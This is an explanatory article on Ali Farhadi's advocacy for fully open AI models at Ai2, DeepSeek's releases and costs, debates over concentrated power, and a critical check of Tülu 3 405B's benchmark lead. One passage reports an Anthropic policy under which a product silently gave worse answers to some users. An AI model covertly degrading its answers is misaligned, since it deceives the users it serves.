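# Ali Farhadi on open AI models, concentrated power and competition with China

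## Who is Ali Farhadi, and what does he mean by an open model?

Ali Farhadi is a computer scientist who was chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research laboratory in Seattle, from July 2023 to March 2026. In that role, he argued that companies and laboratories should develop AI in the open, releasing their models together with everything that outsiders need to study and rebuild them. He thought the secrecy of most leading American companies held back research and put too much power in too few hands. He also came to argue that the United States could keep its lead in AI only by working openly, a point he pressed after the winter of 2024–25, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released two strong models that anyone could download.

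Farhadi's field is computer vision, which deals with images and video. He has been a professor at the University of Washington since 2012 and, according to his Ai2 biography, joined the institute in 2015 to lead its vision research. While there he co-founded Xnor.ai, a startup that made AI models small enough to run on a device without a data centre. Apple bought it in 2020. Reisinger (2020), in *Apple buys artificial intelligence startup Xnor.ai*, relayed a price of about $200 million. Farhadi then led machine learning work at Apple until he returned to Ai2 as chief executive on 31 July 2023. He said in a statement at the time, carried by the Seattle technology news site GeekWire, that the world needed "truly open and transparent AI research".

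### The institute

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, set up Ai2 in 2014, and his fortune has paid for most of it since. In 2022 his estate supplied more than 95% of the institute's $100 million in funding, according to GeekWire. The main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that grew out of Allen's instructions. Ai2 employs roughly 200 people. Farhadi liked to point out that it has no product to defend, telling GeekWire in early 2025, "We're not selling anything." But it does have ties to industry. The president of Microsoft Research sat on its board, and the chipmaker Nvidia and the US National Science Foundation are backing a five-year, $152 million Ai2 project to build open models for science.

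By GeekWire's count, Ai2 released 111 models in 2024, along with the underlying data, code and weights. Many of these were probably different sizes or variants of the same few systems. The first release of OLMo, the institute's main family of language models, consisted of five models.

Farhadi left Ai2 in March 2026 and joined Microsoft soon afterwards. Ai2's board chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to do research at the largest scale, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. Hilf said the board had to ask whether trying to keep up was a good use of philanthropic money. People familiar with the situation told GeekWire that the Fund for Science and Technology was moving from general annual support to funding individual proposals, and that it preferred applications of AI to building models. A spokesperson for the fund said Ai2's mission had not changed.

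### Weights, training and the three kinds of release

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers it learns in training, and no one can run the model without them. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights. In a keynote that the venture capital firm Madrona published as *IA Summit 2023 Ali Farhadi*, Farhadi described the core of training as reading a sentence, pausing, and predicting the next word. After each guess, the training program adjusts the weights to make the right word a little more likely.

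Pretraining repeats this over trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It is the first and most expensive stage, and it produces a base model that can continue a text but makes a poor assistant until post-training makes it useful. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a paper Farhadi co-authored, describes the usual post-training steps. Developers first show the model good example answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, and then apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards the model only when a check confirms its answer. The check might compare a number with the known solution or run a piece of code against tests. For the larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion weights, pretraining and two short follow-on stages took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine.

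Developers choose how much of a model to publish. OpenAI's GPT-4o is a closed model, which means OpenAI keeps the weights private and people can use it only through OpenAI's service. Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek V3 are open-weight models. Anyone can download and run them, but their training data and much of their training code are private. OLMo is fully open, so its training data and code are public too.

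| Model | Kind | Weights | Pretraining data | Code and recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Closed | Private | Private | Private |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | Open-weight | Downloadable, under Meta's own licence | Private | Research paper; much of the training code private |
| DeepSeek V3 | Open-weight | Downloadable | Private; a general description only | Detailed technical report; much of the training code private |
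| OLMo (Ai2) | Fully open | Downloadable, with hundreds of intermediate versions | Downloadable | Published, with training logs |

There are many positions between these. *OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) noted that one developer had described the make-up of its dataset without releasing it, and that another had released part of its data. The OLMo release went much further by including Dolma, a collection of more than two trillion tokens from web pages, code, social media, scientific papers and books. It also gave enough detail for an outsider to reconstruct which text the model was trained on, and in what order.

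A model's licence is a separate matter from what its release contains. Nathan Lambert, who helped build OLMo, pointed out in a Harvard lecture that custom licences like Meta's attach conditions, such as requiring "Llama" in the name of any derived model, and are not open-source licences. DeepSeek uses the permissive MIT licence, according to Lambert (2026), *Open Language Models*.

Weights are enough to run a model, but *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a paper by Ai2's researchers, called them only the "final artifacts" of a long development process, insufficient for many kinds of research. Ettinger and colleagues gave the example of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which researchers often test on open-weight models. If the benchmark questions were already in a model's training data, its score can rise as much under meaningless rewards as under correct ones, and an outsider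 can't tell whether the model is recalling answers or learning. Researchers who have the data can search for the questions and remove them, as Ai2 did for a version of Olmo 3 that it built for such experiments.

### Farhadi's definition

Farhadi reserved the term "open source" for fully open models. In February 2025 he told the Associated Press that it means having "access to every part of the puzzle". He called open-weight models such as Meta's "great" because people could build on the weights, but said they were not open source. He took the standard from software, where a programmer can read someone else's code, change it, reuse any part of it and publish the result for others to do the same. People can reuse a model's weights and even modify them a good deal, but the weights don't show how the model was made.

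Farhadi had given a fuller list in a written statement to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum in late 2023. He described open and closed as the ends of a spectrum, and called a model open when its developer releases the training data, weights, training configurations, evaluations and documentation. He also described a licence Ai2 used at the time, which restricted what people could do with a model according to its risks. Traditional open-source rules forbid such restrictions. When Ai2 released OLMo a few months later, it put the code and weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no restrictions of this kind.

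His definition is strict, and people in the field dispute it. The Letter Two (2024) reported after interviewing him that Ai2 had a whole team working on what "open" should mean. Lambert defines it the same way, but he also comes from Ai2. The definition is awkward for Ai2's own Tülu models, which add openly documented post-training to weights from elsewhere. Those built on Meta's Llama are also missing the parts that Meta withheld.

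Farhadi gave the Associated Press two guesses about why developers who call their models open still withhold the training data. The first is that some of the data contains "a little bit of questionable material." The second is that companies see the data as the real intellectual property, because it strongly influences how the model behaves and is tedious and costly to improve, and they do not want to give away work they have paid for.

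Farhadi's Senate statement adds a legal side to the first reason. He said the law discouraged disclosure because it offered no safe harbour to a developer who published a dataset and then heard from someone who had found their own work in it. A developer who doesn't disclose its data runs less of that risk. Ai2 had a stake in this argument, since it publishes its data and holds that training on copyrighted material is at minimum fair use.

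Both reasons are plausible, and they have different remedies. Legal protection might persuade a company that fears lawsuits, but it would do little to persuade one that sees its data as its main advantage over competitors.

### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model, in late December 2024. It released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, on 20 January 2025.

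With V3 the company published the weights and a long *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that covers the design, the training settings and the hardware. The report says little about the data beyond its size, 14.8 trillion tokens, and that it includes more languages and a larger share of mathematics and programming than before. In a later revision of *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) described the V3 pretraining data as web pages and e-books, and acknowledged that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They did not say which e-books. These details would fit Farhadi's remark about questionable material, though DeepSeek has not given them as a reason for keeping the data private.

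R1 starts from V3's base model. Guo and colleagues first trained that model by reinforcement learning alone, without any example answers. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, a program marked them, and the training method compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward of the attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 attempts are right. The mean is 0.25, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right attempts more probable and the wrong ones less probable. Over thousands of steps, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek used example answers and further rounds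 of training to build the final R1. R1 performed about as well in mathematics as OpenAI's closed reasoning model o1.

DeepSeek released the weights of R1, its experimental version and six smaller models trained on R1's answers. It explained the method in enough detail for others to attempt it, but gave only counts by subject and a few samples for the roughly 800,000 example answers. V3 and R1 are therefore open-weight models and do not meet Farhadi's own test for open source, although he told GeekWire that DeepSeek's success proved that "open source will win".

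### The $5.6 million figure

The most widely repeated figure was V3's training cost, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pretraining accounts for about 96% of that. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a secondhand estimate of roughly $100 million for GPT-4o, since OpenAI has not published a figure.

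This unsettled the American industry because its leading companies were raising and spending enormous sums in the belief that the best models required them. If a run costing under $6 million could produce something comparable, that spending protected them less from competitors than their investors had supposed. DeepSeek was also giving the weights away, so a customer could run the model on its own hardware without paying any developer for access. R1 sharpened the contrast by adding the reasoning ability that OpenAI had been selling. The revised R1 paper puts the cost of the extra training at only $294,000, but that figure was not yet public in January 2025.

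The $5.576 million covers less than many readers assumed. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that it leaves out earlier research and trial experiments. The figure is also a notional rent, not what DeepSeek paid for its chips and staff. The 5,000 chip-hours listed for post-training can hardly cover creating the R1-series model from which V3 learned some of its reasoning.

The figure looks believable as the price of the final run, however, and Ai2's openness helps to show this. Ettinger and colleagues objected to reducing a model's cost to a single dollar figure and published a day-by-day account for Olmo 3 32B, which works out at $2.75 million at the same $2 an hour. Pretraining computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights used for each token (37 billion in V3, 32 billion in Olmo 3) multiplied by the number of tokens. On that basis, V3 needed about 3.1 times as much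 computation as Olmo 3, while DeepSeek reported about 2.7 times as many chip-hours on a closely related Nvidia chip. That would make DeepSeek's run somewhat more efficient than Ai2's, and its use of lower-precision arithmetic could plausibly explain the difference.

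## How would open models keep a few companies from controlling AI?

If a company can train a strong model for a few million dollars, more companies can afford to try. Farhadi also argues that each of them will get further if earlier developers have published their work. Someone who has a model's weights, data and code can inspect it, change it, run it without asking anyone, and build the next model from it. As more people can do these things, it gets harder for any one owner to dictate what AI costs, what people may do with it and who may improve it.

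Farhadi argued for open models mostly on the grounds of progress and safety. He seems never to have said explicitly that a few companies would control AI unless developers worked in the open. That conclusion comes partly from Ai2's statements and is partly inferred from his general case. He did come close to saying it. The *New York Times* reported in October 2023 that he was calling for "radical openness" to democratise AI research and development. A year later, in The AI Economy's interview *Meet Ai2* (2024), he said, "I don't believe in the future where there are a small number of models."

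Farhadi doubted that one general model could do everything well, so he predicted a "ginormous ocean of models", each built for particular tasks. But many models can still be built on base models from a few developers. In the 2023 keynote that Madrona published, Farhadi pointed to the rapidly growing number of models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, that people had made by training a shared base model a little further. Those models all inherited choices made by the base model's developer.

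### What outsiders can do with an open model

Inspection affects who holds power over AI because it lets people other than a model's owner judge the model. "Without actual openness, it's hard to be scientific about the evaluation," Farhadi said at a June 2024 event covered in Axios' *Allen Institute CEO*. He told The AI Economy about a model that had scored impossibly well on a test dataset Ai2 had built. He learned only later that its developer had given the model part of the answer, on purpose or by mistake.

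Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), a statement published four months after Farhadi left the institute, lists studies that depended on a fully open model. Researchers at Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's training data and intermediate versions to show that paraphrased copies of benchmark questions can exaggerate a model's progress. Another group studied whether a model's self-reported knowledge cutoff matches the information it actually relies on. Ai2 also made explicit the link to power that Farhadi had left implicit, writing that the ability to understand AI "shouldn't be locked up in a few hands" and that without open materials a small number of companies could end up setting more of the field's technical direction.

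Farhadi made the same argument about safety, asking the Axios audience whether they would rather face a threat that "only a handful of people can fix" or one that millions of experts could work on. People who worry about misuse reply that with open models, those who would cause the threat can get the technology too.

Farhadi put the most stress on being able to change a model. "The biggest threat to AI innovation is the closed nature of the practice," he told the Associated Press, and his comparison with open-source software included the right to fork, or split off a separate version and develop it independently. He told The AI Economy that people may need to change something early in a model's development, where finished weights are of limited help. His main example was science. A biologist searching for a gene structure can download a model trained on ordinary text and adjust it, but he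 thought this would help only to a point, and he wanted scientists to be able to train their own models.

Running a model without permission takes only the weights, so DeepSeek V3 and, within the limits of Meta's licence, Llama offer this freedom too. In his July 2026 essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, gives an example of the risk to users of closed models. He describes an Anthropic policy that let one of the company's products silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems with it. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski criticised the policy itself less than Anthropic's assumption that it had the right to make that decision. Someone running a downloaded model on their own hardware doesn't face this problem, because the developer can't alter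 their copy.

Farhadi's demand for data and code matters most for the last ability, building the next model. In his keynote he said that a laboratory that wants to match a rival's closed model runs "hundreds of very, very expensive experiments" to rediscover what the rival already knows. A rich company can afford this and a small one often can't, so secrecy favours the rich company even if both have equally good researchers. In his statement to the US Senate, Farhadi gave the contrasting example of ELMo, an early language model that Ai2 released in 2018 with its weights, code and a detailed paper. He said that this let other people build substantially better models by working on its limitations.

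Others have made the argument about power more directly than Farhadi did. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) told the US government that open models can "combat the concentration of power". *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter from NVIDIA, makes a similar claim about competition.

### What openness leaves with the large firms

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West dispute that conclusion in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in *Nature* in 2024. Whittaker is president of the Signal Foundation, which runs the messaging app, and West co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. They accept that open systems bring benefits, since outsiders can examine, reuse and build on them, and the most open ones allow some independent oversight.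 But they conclude that openness alone does not change the concentration of power in AI.

Widder, Whittaker and West reach this conclusion by asking who controls each ingredient of an AI system. A model needs enormous computing power, which few organisations own. It needs people to write, label and rank examples and to screen out harmful material, and publishing one dataset doesn't fund the work of producing the next. It also needs software frameworks, and the two leading ones, PyTorch and TensorFlow, came from Meta and Google. When outsiders improve a company's open model using the company's own tools, the company can easily add the improvements to its products. The large firms also own many of the cloud services and applications through which a model reaches its users. They add that companies use the language of openness to shape regulation in their favour.

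The figures on computing power support them. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, noted in a 2024 report that Meta expected to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of that year, while leading universities had hundreds. Ai2's Olmo 3 32B took about 1.4 million chip-hours to train. A university with 500 such chips could repeat the run in just under four months if it used them for nothing else. Meta's chips could in principle supply the same chip-hours in about four hours. Ai2's openness helps the university a lot by sparing it the work of discovering the recipe, but the university still needs the chips.

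Olmo 3 is small by the standards of the leading companies. Konwinski puts the total cost of a new version of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at the time, in the billions of dollars. That figure covers more than the $2.75 million rental value of Olmo 3's run, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the difference in coverage could not plausibly explain a gap of several hundred times.

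NTIA wrote in its report that open weights "decentralize AI market control from a few large AI developers". It also wrote that they were unlikely to have much effect on the industry that builds advanced models, because of constraints such as access to computing power. These claims can both be true because open weights help organisations that use AI more than those that build advanced models. A hospital that wants to summarise its records only needs a model good enough for the job, and it gains bargaining power once it can download one. A laboratory trying to build the world's most capable model gains some knowledge from open releases but still has to find the money to build it.

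So openness probably does more to protect AI users than to create rivals at the frontier. That protection weakens the further open models lag behind closed ones. If a closed model is much better at something a customer needs, its owner can charge more for it and set conditions on its use, even if weaker models are free. Farhadi said in 2024 that the gap between open and closed models was narrowing.

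He also thought the costs were falling. He told The AI Economy that Molmo, Ai2's family of models for images and text, had learned from 600,000 to 700,000 images, while comparable models had used about six billion. He concluded that many more people could now build such systems. The comparison somewhat understates the data Molmo needed, because it was built from components already trained on far larger datasets. Ai2's Tülu 3 405B likewise builds on a base model that Meta paid to pretrain. Openness helped a small laboratory build both models, but the laboratory still relied heavily on work done by large ones.

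### Paying for an open alternative

One reply to Widder, Whittaker and West is that few serious advocates of openness think it is enough by itself, and Farhadi did not think so either. His first recommendation to the Senate in 2023 was public investment in computing power, data and, above all, evaluation. He warned that the United States was not spending enough to close the widening gap between research and industry. He supported the National AI Research Resource, a federal programme to give researchers access to such resources, and Ai2 had committed its Dolma dataset to the pilot.

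Konwinski has developed this reply more fully. He takes seriously the dangers of advanced AI, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and says the answer is not "openness at all costs". He proposes a research commons, an institution where scientists from many universities and companies would share frontier-scale computing, access to the best models and operational support. Governments, philanthropists and willing companies would pay for it. He thinks the best researchers should not have to join a closed laboratory to do important work, and that having more people look for mistakes would make AI safer.

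Konwinski's precedent is the internet. Vint Cerf helped design protocols that let any network connect to any other, and Tim Berners-Lee designed the web so that anyone could build on it. Konwinski argues that large telecommunications and computing firms had every incentive to close these systems, and that they stayed open because of decisions made by particular people. The comparison supports his case on the politics more than on the economics, because one more person can adopt a protocol at almost no cost, while each new frontier model needs another very large training run.

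Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded commons would not match the budgets of the largest companies. He hopes that having less money would push its researchers towards new designs and safety methods that the companies overlook. DeepSeek's efficiency despite limits on its access to chips gives some reason to think this could happen. But a commons that is always behind would weaken the companies' hold on knowledge without ending their lead. It would also need a way to stop the managers who allocate its chips from becoming gatekeepers themselves.

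This still seems the best answer to the *Nature* paper, because it directly addresses the scarce resources. Openness would then make public money go further, since groups could use one another's results instead of repeating the work.

### Farhadi's move to Microsoft

Ai2 was already doing part of what Konwinski proposes, and its leaders had found the cost hard to justify. The institute announced Farhadi's departure on 12 March 2026, and he left the next day. Bill Hilf, the board chair, told GeekWire that he and Farhadi had been discussing the departure for about six months. Asked why Farhadi couldn't pursue large-scale research at Ai2, Hilf said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit."

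Later that month GeekWire reported that Microsoft was hiring Farhadi along with Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led the OLMo project, and Ranjay Krishna, who led the work on Molmo. Ai2's chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht, went too. They joined the Superintelligence team, which Microsoft had formed the previous November to build its own advanced models and depend less on OpenAI. The three researchers kept their posts at the University of Washington.

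Farhadi said in an August interview for GeekWire's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026) that he chose Microsoft because it offered work that "goes beyond what a frontier lab can do alone". He thought the field was moving on from simply training models, and that the advantage would go to whoever could combine them with business data, software platforms, distribution and customers. He said there were "not that many places" with all of these at scale. His list overlaps heavily with what Widder, Whittaker and West had said openness leaves in the hands of large firms. Farhadi was explaining a job choice and didn't present it as a concession to them, but the interview strongly suggests that they had identified the right assets.

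Money probably also contributed to the departures. GeekWire judged that the Fund for Science and Technology's preference for applied work helped to explain why people who build models had left, though the fund's spokesperson said its plans were still under development. Hilf said every programme planned for 2026 had full funding, so Ai2 was not about to run out of money. Farhadi shared the fund's interest in applications. In GeekWire's *What's next for the Allen Institute for AI* (2025), he had described solving real problems as "the dream for us" and said Ai2 was moving that way.

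By a rough comparison, Olmo 3's training run cost less than a thousandth of the fund's $3.1 billion at rental prices, so a philanthropy of this size can keep paying for models like Olmo. But one frontier model could use up much of the endowment, and a developer soon has to build another. The departures are therefore good evidence that a single nonprofit can't pay to stay at the frontier, but little evidence of whether open models are worth building at the scale Ai2 could afford. They also fit Konwinski's worry about talent, since several of the most experienced builders of fully open models now work for a company that has not released its frontier models.

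Farhadi told GeekWire in August that he remained "a big advocate of open source". He said the industry had changed since his time at Ai2 because there were now more credible Western open-source models and businesses forming around them. GeekWire did not report whether he meant fully open models or only models with downloadable weights, a large difference by his own definition. He didn't rule out an open release from Microsoft, though GeekWire saw no sign of one in the near term.

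His current work at Microsoft takes a different approach to customers' dependence. The company is adapting models for particular organisations, including a healthcare model with the Mayo Clinic based on the clinic's own data, and it promises to keep such data private. A customer gets a model that suits its needs and some assurance that its knowledge won't leak to competitors, but it still depends on Microsoft unless Microsoft also hands over the weights.

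### Ai2's work since he left

Peter Clark, a founding member of Ai2, became interim chief executive and said that its mission and partnerships would continue. The institute has kept publishing fully open work. Ai2 (2026) presented its recent research in October at COLM, a conference on language models. This research included Olmo Hybrid, a language model with a mixed architecture, and Asta, a set of AI tools for scientists.

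Bishop (2026), in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*, reported in November that Google was giving Ai2 about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn NeuralGCM, Google's AI weather model, into an open-source tool for projecting the climate five to 50 years ahead. Ai2 plans to add the ocean to the model, make it more reliable in a warmer world and release the training code. The public will be able to inspect and modify the tool, but the starting model, money and computing credits all come from Google, one of the largest companies in AI.

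On 30 November Ai2 began a week of four fully open releases with Olmicro, five language models that share a design and a training recipe and range from 275 million to 2.7 billion weights. Ai2 published versions saved throughout training, along with the code, logs and test results. A researcher can watch an ability appear during training, or continue from an earlier version with a different recipe. The largest Olmicro model is about a twelfth the size of Olmo 3 32B, which makes such experiments feasible for many university groups. The next day Ai2 released a research agent with four billion weights, described in *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, that learned to search for information entirely in simulated search environments.

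## Did Tülu 3 405B beat DeepSeek V3?

On Ai2's own tests, Tülu 3 405B beat DeepSeek V3 by a small margin. Ai2 released the model, which has 405 billion weights, on 30 January 2025, ten days after DeepSeek released R1. In *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025), Ai2 claimed "a consistent edge over DeepSeek V3, especially with the inclusion of safety benchmarks." The edge was less consistent than Ai2 claimed, and an apparent error in its results table doubled the reported margin.

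Ai2 presented the model as an American answer to DeepSeek. It told GeekWire that the release showed the United States could produce competitive open-source AI free from the influence of big technology companies. Hannaneh Hajishirzi, then a senior research director at Ai2, said in Tech Brew's *Allen Institute says its open-source model can beat DeepSeek* that applying Ai2's training method to an American open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, could "close the gap, or even outperform DeepSeek V3".

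### The recipe

Tülu 3 is a post-training recipe. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) published it in *Tülu 3*, along with models of 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Two months later, Ai2 applied nearly the same recipe to the largest Llama base model to make Tülu 3 405B.

The researchers began by listing the skills they wanted to improve, such as mathematics, coding and following precise instructions, and assembling about 23 million prompts, most of them from public datasets. To fill gaps, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o write new problems. They varied the results by having it write from the point of view of different invented people, drawn from a pool of about 250,000. They also removed prompts that overlapped with their test questions, having found such overlap in several popular datasets.

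The next stage was supervised finetuning, in which the model learns from example answers. The recipe uses about 940,000 prompts, and the 405B model trained on the examples twice.

Example answers don't show a model what to avoid, so the third stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one judged better than the other. The answers came from both Tülu and other models. DPO adjusts the model's weights to widen the gap in probability between the better answer and the worse one, relative to the gap at the start of the stage. Ai2 used a version that corrects for answer length. The researchers also tried PPO, a more traditional reinforcement learning method, but it scored slightly lower and took 28 hours on two machines, compared with four hours on one machine for DPO.

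The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the training method tries to maximise

reward − β × drift

where the reward is 10 if a program confirms the final answer and 0 if it does not. Drift measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those it had at the start of the stage, and β, which was 0.05 for the 405B model, sets how much that costs. In their experiments with smaller models, Lambert and colleagues found that more drift usually meant lower average scores across all their tests.

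Suppose the problem is to find how many positive whole numbers below 100 are divisible by both 4 and 6. In one attempt, the model identifies these as the multiples of 12, counts eight and answers 8. The program compares this with the stored solution and awards 10 points. In another attempt, the model multiplies 4 by 6, counts the multiples of 24 and answers 4, which earns nothing. A second, smaller model estimates how many points an attempt will earn. If the estimate was 4, the first attempt scored 6 points above it and the second scored 4 below. Leaving drift aside, training then makes the steps in the first attempt more likely and those in the second less likely. The program checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess of 8 would also earn 10 points.

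Ai2 ran this stage for 75 training steps, which took 46 hours on 256 chips. It used only the training problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, because the model had already nearly mastered the easier problems used to train the smaller Tülu models, and instruction-following exercises had helped little in early runs. The model was still improving when Ai2 ran out of computing power and had to stop earlier than planned.

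In those 75 steps the model's score on the MATH test rose from 59.9 to 67.3. Nearly half of that gain recovered points lost in the previous stage, DPO, which had lowered the score from 63.4. Ai2 said that RLVR improved MATH scores more at this size than in its smaller models (7.4 points, against 1.7 for the 8B model and 0.7 for the 70B model). But the smaller models trained on a mixture of tasks, and the 70B model gained less than the 8B one, so this is weak evidence that size was the reason.

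### How close was this to DeepSeek's method?

Hajishirzi told Tech Brew that DeepSeek's technique was "pretty much, I would even argue, identical" to Ai2's, and pointed out that Ai2 had published first, in late November 2024. Asked whether DeepSeek had copied it, she said she didn't know and that each team could have come up with the idea independently.

She was right about the rewards. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek also used a program to check final answers in mathematics and run code against tests. It gave equal weight to a second reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes similar rewards for V3, so both models in Ai2's comparison had learned partly from automatically checked answers.

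The two laboratories differed in how they decided whether an attempt was better than expected. Ai2 used PPO, which needs the second model to make the estimate. DeepSeek used its own method, GRPO, which scores each attempt against the rest of its group and needs no second model. DeepSeek had already used GRPO for its earlier V2 model, and Ai2 named it in the Tülu announcement as a possible method for future work.

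Independent discovery seems the more likely explanation. Lambert and colleagues cited several earlier methods that used known answers to improve a model's reasoning, including VinePPO, a 2024 method that gave right-or-wrong rewards on the same kinds of maths problems. They simplified the approach, extended it to following instructions and made it part of a general post-training recipe. DeepSeek released V3 only about a month after Ai2's paper, and had used an internal R1 model to write training examples for it, so its work on reasoning was probably well under way before it could have read the paper.

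But DeepSeek took the method much further. R1-Zero, the experimental version of R1 that learned without example answers, trained for 10,400 steps on about 5.3 million attempts, compared with 75 steps and about 139,000 attempts for Tülu 3 405B. R1-Zero could also write more than 32,000 tokens per attempt, and later twice that, while Tülu could write a couple of thousand at most. The longer limit gave R1-Zero room to learn to check its work and try another approach, which is how it came to reason at length.

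### The scores

Lambert and colleagues tested Tülu, V3 and GPT-4o on ten benchmarks. Higher scores are better on all of them, and the last column shows Tülu's lead over V3.

| Test | What it covers | Tülu 3 405B | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4o | Tülu's lead over V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 87.0 | 82.1 | 87.9 | +4.9 |
| PopQA | Recall of facts, many obscure | 55.5 | 44.9 | 53.6 | +10.6 |
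| BigBenchHard | Reasoning puzzles | 88.6 | 89.5 | 83.3 | −0.9 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 67.3 | 72.5 | 68.8 | −5.2 |
| GSM8K | School word problems | 95.5 | 94.1 | 91.7 | +1.4 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 95.9 | 94.6 | 97.0 | +1.3 |
| HumanEval+ | The same tasks, checked more strictly | 92.9 | 91.6 | 92.7 | +1.3 |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 86.0 | 88.0 | 84.8 | −2.0 |
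| AlpacaEval 2 | Chat, judged by an AI model | 51.4 | 53.5 | 65.0 | −2.1 |
| Safety | Average of six safety tests | 86.7 | 72.2 | 90.9 | +14.5 |
| Average without safety | | 80.0 | 79.0 | 80.5 | +1.0 |
| Average with safety, as published | | 80.7 | 75.9 | 81.6 | +4.8 |
| Average with safety, recalculated | | 80.7 | 78.3 | 81.6 | +2.4 |

Tülu leads V3 on six tests and trails on four, including MATH, which Tülu's last stage of training targeted. GPT-4o has the highest average whether or not the safety tests are included. Ai2 claimed only "competitive or superior performance" to V3 and GPT-4o, and in a newsletter the next month Ai2 (2025) described Tülu as "on par with GPT-4o". TechTarget's *Ai2's new model more open than DeepSeek* reported a stronger claim, that Tülu performed better than both.

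The published average for V3 with safety, 75.9, does not match its scores. The ten scores add up to 783.0, so the average should be 78.3. An average of 75.9 would require a safety score of about 48 instead of 72.2. All the other averages in the comparison are correct, so the 75.9 is probably left over from an earlier version of the results. With the correct average, Tülu's lead is 2.4 points. The April 2025 revision of the paper still has the wrong average, and so did the model card, Ai2's *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 405B*, in July 2026.

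Even the smaller lead depends on safety and PopQA. Safety accounts for more than half of it. Without safety, Tülu is ahead only because of PopQA, and without both, V3 leads by about 0.2 points. Ai2 had good reason to count safety, since people who deploy a model care whether it helps with harmful requests, and Ai2's recipe included about 111,000 prompts on safety and on when to decline. But safety scores are little help in judging which model is better at mathematics or programming.

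Meta probably deserves most of the credit for Tülu 3's PopQA score. Meta's assistant version of Llama 3.1 405B scored 52.9 and another group's version scored 54.2, so three different kinds of post-training, including Ai2's, gave similar results on the same model pretrained by Meta. Meta's assistant also averages 79.0 with safety included, slightly above V3's corrected figure. Ai2's recipe improved on Meta's version by 1.7 points overall, mostly through a much better score on AlpacaEval 2.

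### Would other tests give the same result?

Ai2 ran all of these tests itself and set the conditions. It released the testing code, which lets others check the results. DeepSeek had reported quite different scores for V3 a month earlier. Both laboratories also tested Meta's assistant version of Llama 3.1 405B, and comparing their scores for it helps show how much the conditions mattered.

| Test | Llama, DeepSeek's result | Llama, Ai2's result | V3, DeepSeek's result | V3, Ai2's result |
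|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.6 | 88.0 | 88.5 | 82.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 40.5 | 38.5 | 70.0 | 53.5 |
| MATH | 73.8 | 66.6 | 90.2 | 72.5 |

Llama's scores on the first two tests hardly changed between laboratories, while V3 scored much lower in Ai2's tests than in DeepSeek's. On MATH, both models' scores fell, but V3's fell much further. Differences in testing methods explain some of these gaps. DeepSeek used 500 problems from MATH and let models write up to 8,192 tokens, twice Ai2's limit, which may have helped V3 finish longer calculations. The laboratories also worded their prompts differently, and each had an interest in its own model doing well.

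The choice of test conditions can change the ranking. If DeepSeek's own scores for V3 on MMLU and AlpacaEval 2 replaced Ai2's, V3 would average 81.5 without safety, ahead of Tülu's 80.0, and the two would be almost level with safety included. Mixing results from two laboratories isn't a fair test of either model, but it means that a lead of one or two points can't establish which model was better.

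Tülu had another advantage, because Ai2 had used these ten tests to develop its recipe. The researchers checked for this in their smaller models with seven tests they had set aside. Tülu 3 70B had beaten Meta's assistant of the same size on the development tests, by 76.2 to 74.1, but it lost on the new ones, by 47.2 to 51.3. Lambert and colleagues noted that they couldn't tell whether Meta had used any of those seven tests itself. They also concluded that they had fitted the recipe to the MATH test to some extent. The paper has no similar check for the 405B model, so its results may also overstate how well it compares with V3.

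Ai2's comparison did not include R1. This was reasonable in one way, since R1 reasons at length before answering and Tülu and V3 do not. But R1 had caused much of the alarm that week, and it was well ahead of both models. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 97.3 on its selection of MATH problems and 90.8 on MMLU. Ai2's result therefore provided little evidence about whether an American open model could match the best one from China.

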